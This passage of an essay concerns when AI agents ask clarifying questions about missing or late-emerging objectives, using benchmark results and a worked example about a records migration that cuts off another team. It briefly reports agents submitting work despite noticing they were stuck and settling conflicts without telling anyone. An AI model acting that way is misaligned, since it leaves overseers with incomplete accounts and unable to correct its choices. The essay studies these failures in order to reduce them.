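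The results for missing constraints were different. In the tool tasks, knowing the constraint from the start made no difference (0.12 either way), so timing couldn't matter. In code repair it made a large difference, and most of the benefit remained even when the agent learned the constraint 70% of the way through. An agent that is late in the move when it finds a legal limit on outages should therefore not assume that it is too late to use it.

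Gulati and colleagues explain the decline with a simple bound. If V(t) is the value of the missing information at time t, and C(t) is the share of actions so far that depend on it, then

V(t) ≤ V(0) × (1 − C(t))

The bound assumes that the agent can't undo what it has already done. This is too strict if read literally, because after a single action that depended on the goal, C is 1 and the information should be worthless, even though the agent could easily start again. But the idea is useful for the records. If A has already cut the other team off for 6 of its 12 hours, learning about the outage can spare the team at most the other 6. A late answer keeps more of its value if the agent can easily undo a step.

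In a separate test, three models each ran 100 sessions of the office tasks and could ask questions at any time. The prompt warned them that critical information might be missing. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Gulati and colleagues call GPT-5.2 an over-clarifier, which is an odd label because every task had something missing and the model asked in only about half of the sessions. Its questions didn't help much, though. It succeeded in 3% of sessions, compared with 11% for Sonnet.

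### Objectives nobody can name at the start

Settling the goal in the first few actions works if the principal knows the goal and has merely left it out. But the agent with the records couldn't have asked about the outage at the start, because neither it nor the company knew that another team was using the old system.

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, show how much an agent can miss if it asks before exploring. Their 300 coding and database tasks contain 1,131 gaps, about a fifth of which are contradictions. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the databases, but only 11% when it had just the task description. The drop was smallest for contradictions, since both sides often appeared in the description.

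Some requirements don't exist yet when work begins. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) built 61 software tasks in which the user adds requests after trying the result. Of 147 groups of later requirements, 85 depended on something that neither side had mentioned or discovered before. Across 12 models, success was 51.6% when the requests arrived in stages and 40.3% when the user stated everything at the outset. The staged runs gave the models more turns, which may account for part of the difference, but late requirements needn't ruin a task. Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reality Is the Final Verifier* that people learn what they want by seeing what they get, so they can't just think harder beforehand. For example, someone might not realise that refunds need human approval until an agent has paid out a four-figure one.

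So the agent should look for conflicts early, even when it has nothing to ask yet. Before moving any records, it could spend a few minutes listing who connects to the old system. Suppose this check has a one-in-ten chance of finding a team that A would cut off for 12 hours. If it finds one, switching to B would gain 75 points on average, so the check is worth 7.5 points, or $120. Finding the team halfway through A would be worth much less.

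### How well agents now choose their questions

Trinh and colleagues score an agent's questions with a measure called Ask-F1:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of an agent's questions that concern a real gap, and recall is the share of gaps it asks about. An agent that asks 50 questions to cover four of five gaps has 8% precision and a combined score of only 14.5%, so the scoring discourages asking about everything.

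In April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7% of the database tasks when it had all the information, but only 39.3% when it had to decide what to ask. GPT-5.4 fell from 86.0% to 17.3%. No model passed 10% on the coding tasks. GPT-5.4 mostly acted on wrong beliefs without noticing that it lacked information, while Claude Opus 4.6 often noticed that it was stuck and submitted its work anyway.

Models have improved a lot since then, and much of what looked like a basic lack of judgment in the spring was gone by the end of the year. In the current ranking on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* page, GPT-5.4 scores 9.7 out of 100 over all the tasks, GPT-6 Astra 65.3 and Claude Fable 5.2 77.3.

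The benchmark tests only part of the rule. Every gap in it is critical, so an agent never has to decide whether a real gap is too minor to mention, and the simulated human always answers. The training method that Trinh and colleagues tried has a similar limit. They gave a 32-billion-parameter model 0.3 points for each question that addressed a gap and subtracted 0.1 for each that didn't. Leaving aside the extra reward at the end of a task, asking a question raises the expected reward if it has more than a one-in-four chance of addressing a gap. The model got better at asking and at the tasks, even on a type of task it hadn't trained on. But the reward is the same whether the question concerns the name of a database column or a 12-hour outage. To train an agent for the records case, the reward for a question would have to vary with what depends on it.

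### Acting when nobody answers

Sometimes the question is worth asking but the manager is asleep. The agent can start with work that every option needs, such as backing up the records. As long as such work remains, waiting for an answer doesn't delay the task.

After that, it should prefer steps it can undo. Such steps are usually available. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of nearly a million actions by agents were irreversible. But Claude made those estimates by looking at actions one at a time, and a reversible action can have permanent effects. For example, the team will still have lost hours of work time even if the agent restores its access.

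The agent should compare the price of keeping an option open with what the option could be worth. Suppose the agent starts on B and could still switch to C for a $50 fee. Within the range of 60 to 180 points, C is never more than $80 better than B. Paying a few dollars to keep C available may be sensible, but paying $100 can't be.

The same figures tell the agent when to reopen the choice. The $50 fee is worth 3.125 points, and C's lead over B exceeds that only if the outage's rating is above about 169 points, or $225 an hour. The agent can write this down before it starts:

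| Entry | For the records |
|---|---|
| Choice | B instead of A |
| Trade-off made | 15 more hours of work, $400 saved, 10 fewer hours of outage |
| Assumption | An hour of outage is worth $80 to $240 |
| How to undo it | Switch to C for $50, until B's outage begins |
| What would reopen it | A price above $225 an hour, a second affected team, or a legal limit that B would break |

Setting the conditions in advance keeps the agent from reconsidering the whole plan every time a message arrives, and from explaining away a message that ought to change its mind. A second team of the same kind, for instance, would double the outage's rating to an average of 240, and C would then beat B by 15 points. But if the manager writes that an hour of outage is worth $150, the agent can carry on.

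The agent should send this record to the manager at once, since many agents settle conflicts without telling anyone. Silence doesn't mean the manager approves. If the manager replies or the other team complains, the agent has evidence for next time, even if it is too late for this move. Krentsel and colleagues similarly propose that people revise software requirements after seeing how a program behaves in use.

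### Objections to the rule

An agent that is confident in the wrong range will calculate that no question is worth asking. If it believes that the rating lies between 30 and 150 when the company would say 300, it puts the value of asking at zero and loses $400 by choosing B over C. GPT-5.4's failures in HiL-Bench followed this pattern. The agent can widen its range or test how far the rating would have to move to change the choice, but it can't put a sensible probability on an objective it hasn't thought of. A developer can compensate by requiring the agent to ask before certain actions, such as any that do lasting harm to people outside the company, regardless of how useful it expects the answer to be.

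The calculation also counts only what the agent learns from asking, but an answer can give permission too. If only the head of the other team may agree to the outage, the agent has to ask even if it is certain the answer will be yes.

If the agent pauses with the old system already switched off, every hour of waiting is another hour of outage. At the average rating, each hour costs $160 on top of the $53 for the company's time, so a question worth $10 justifies less than three minutes' wait. The agent should score a pause like any other course of action, with its own cost, duration and outage. Restoring the other team's access before asking will often be better than pausing immediately.

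Some work moves too fast for the agent to ask questions. An agent defending a network may have seconds to decide whether to disconnect a server that staff are using. Its principal must tell it beforehand what an hour of lost work is worth and which servers it must never disconnect. These instructions cover many incidents, so they justify far more thought than any single incident would. They won't cover an objective discovered during an attack. For that case the principal can only choose a default, such as disconnecting the server for ten minutes and calling someone, and accept that it will sometimes be wrong.
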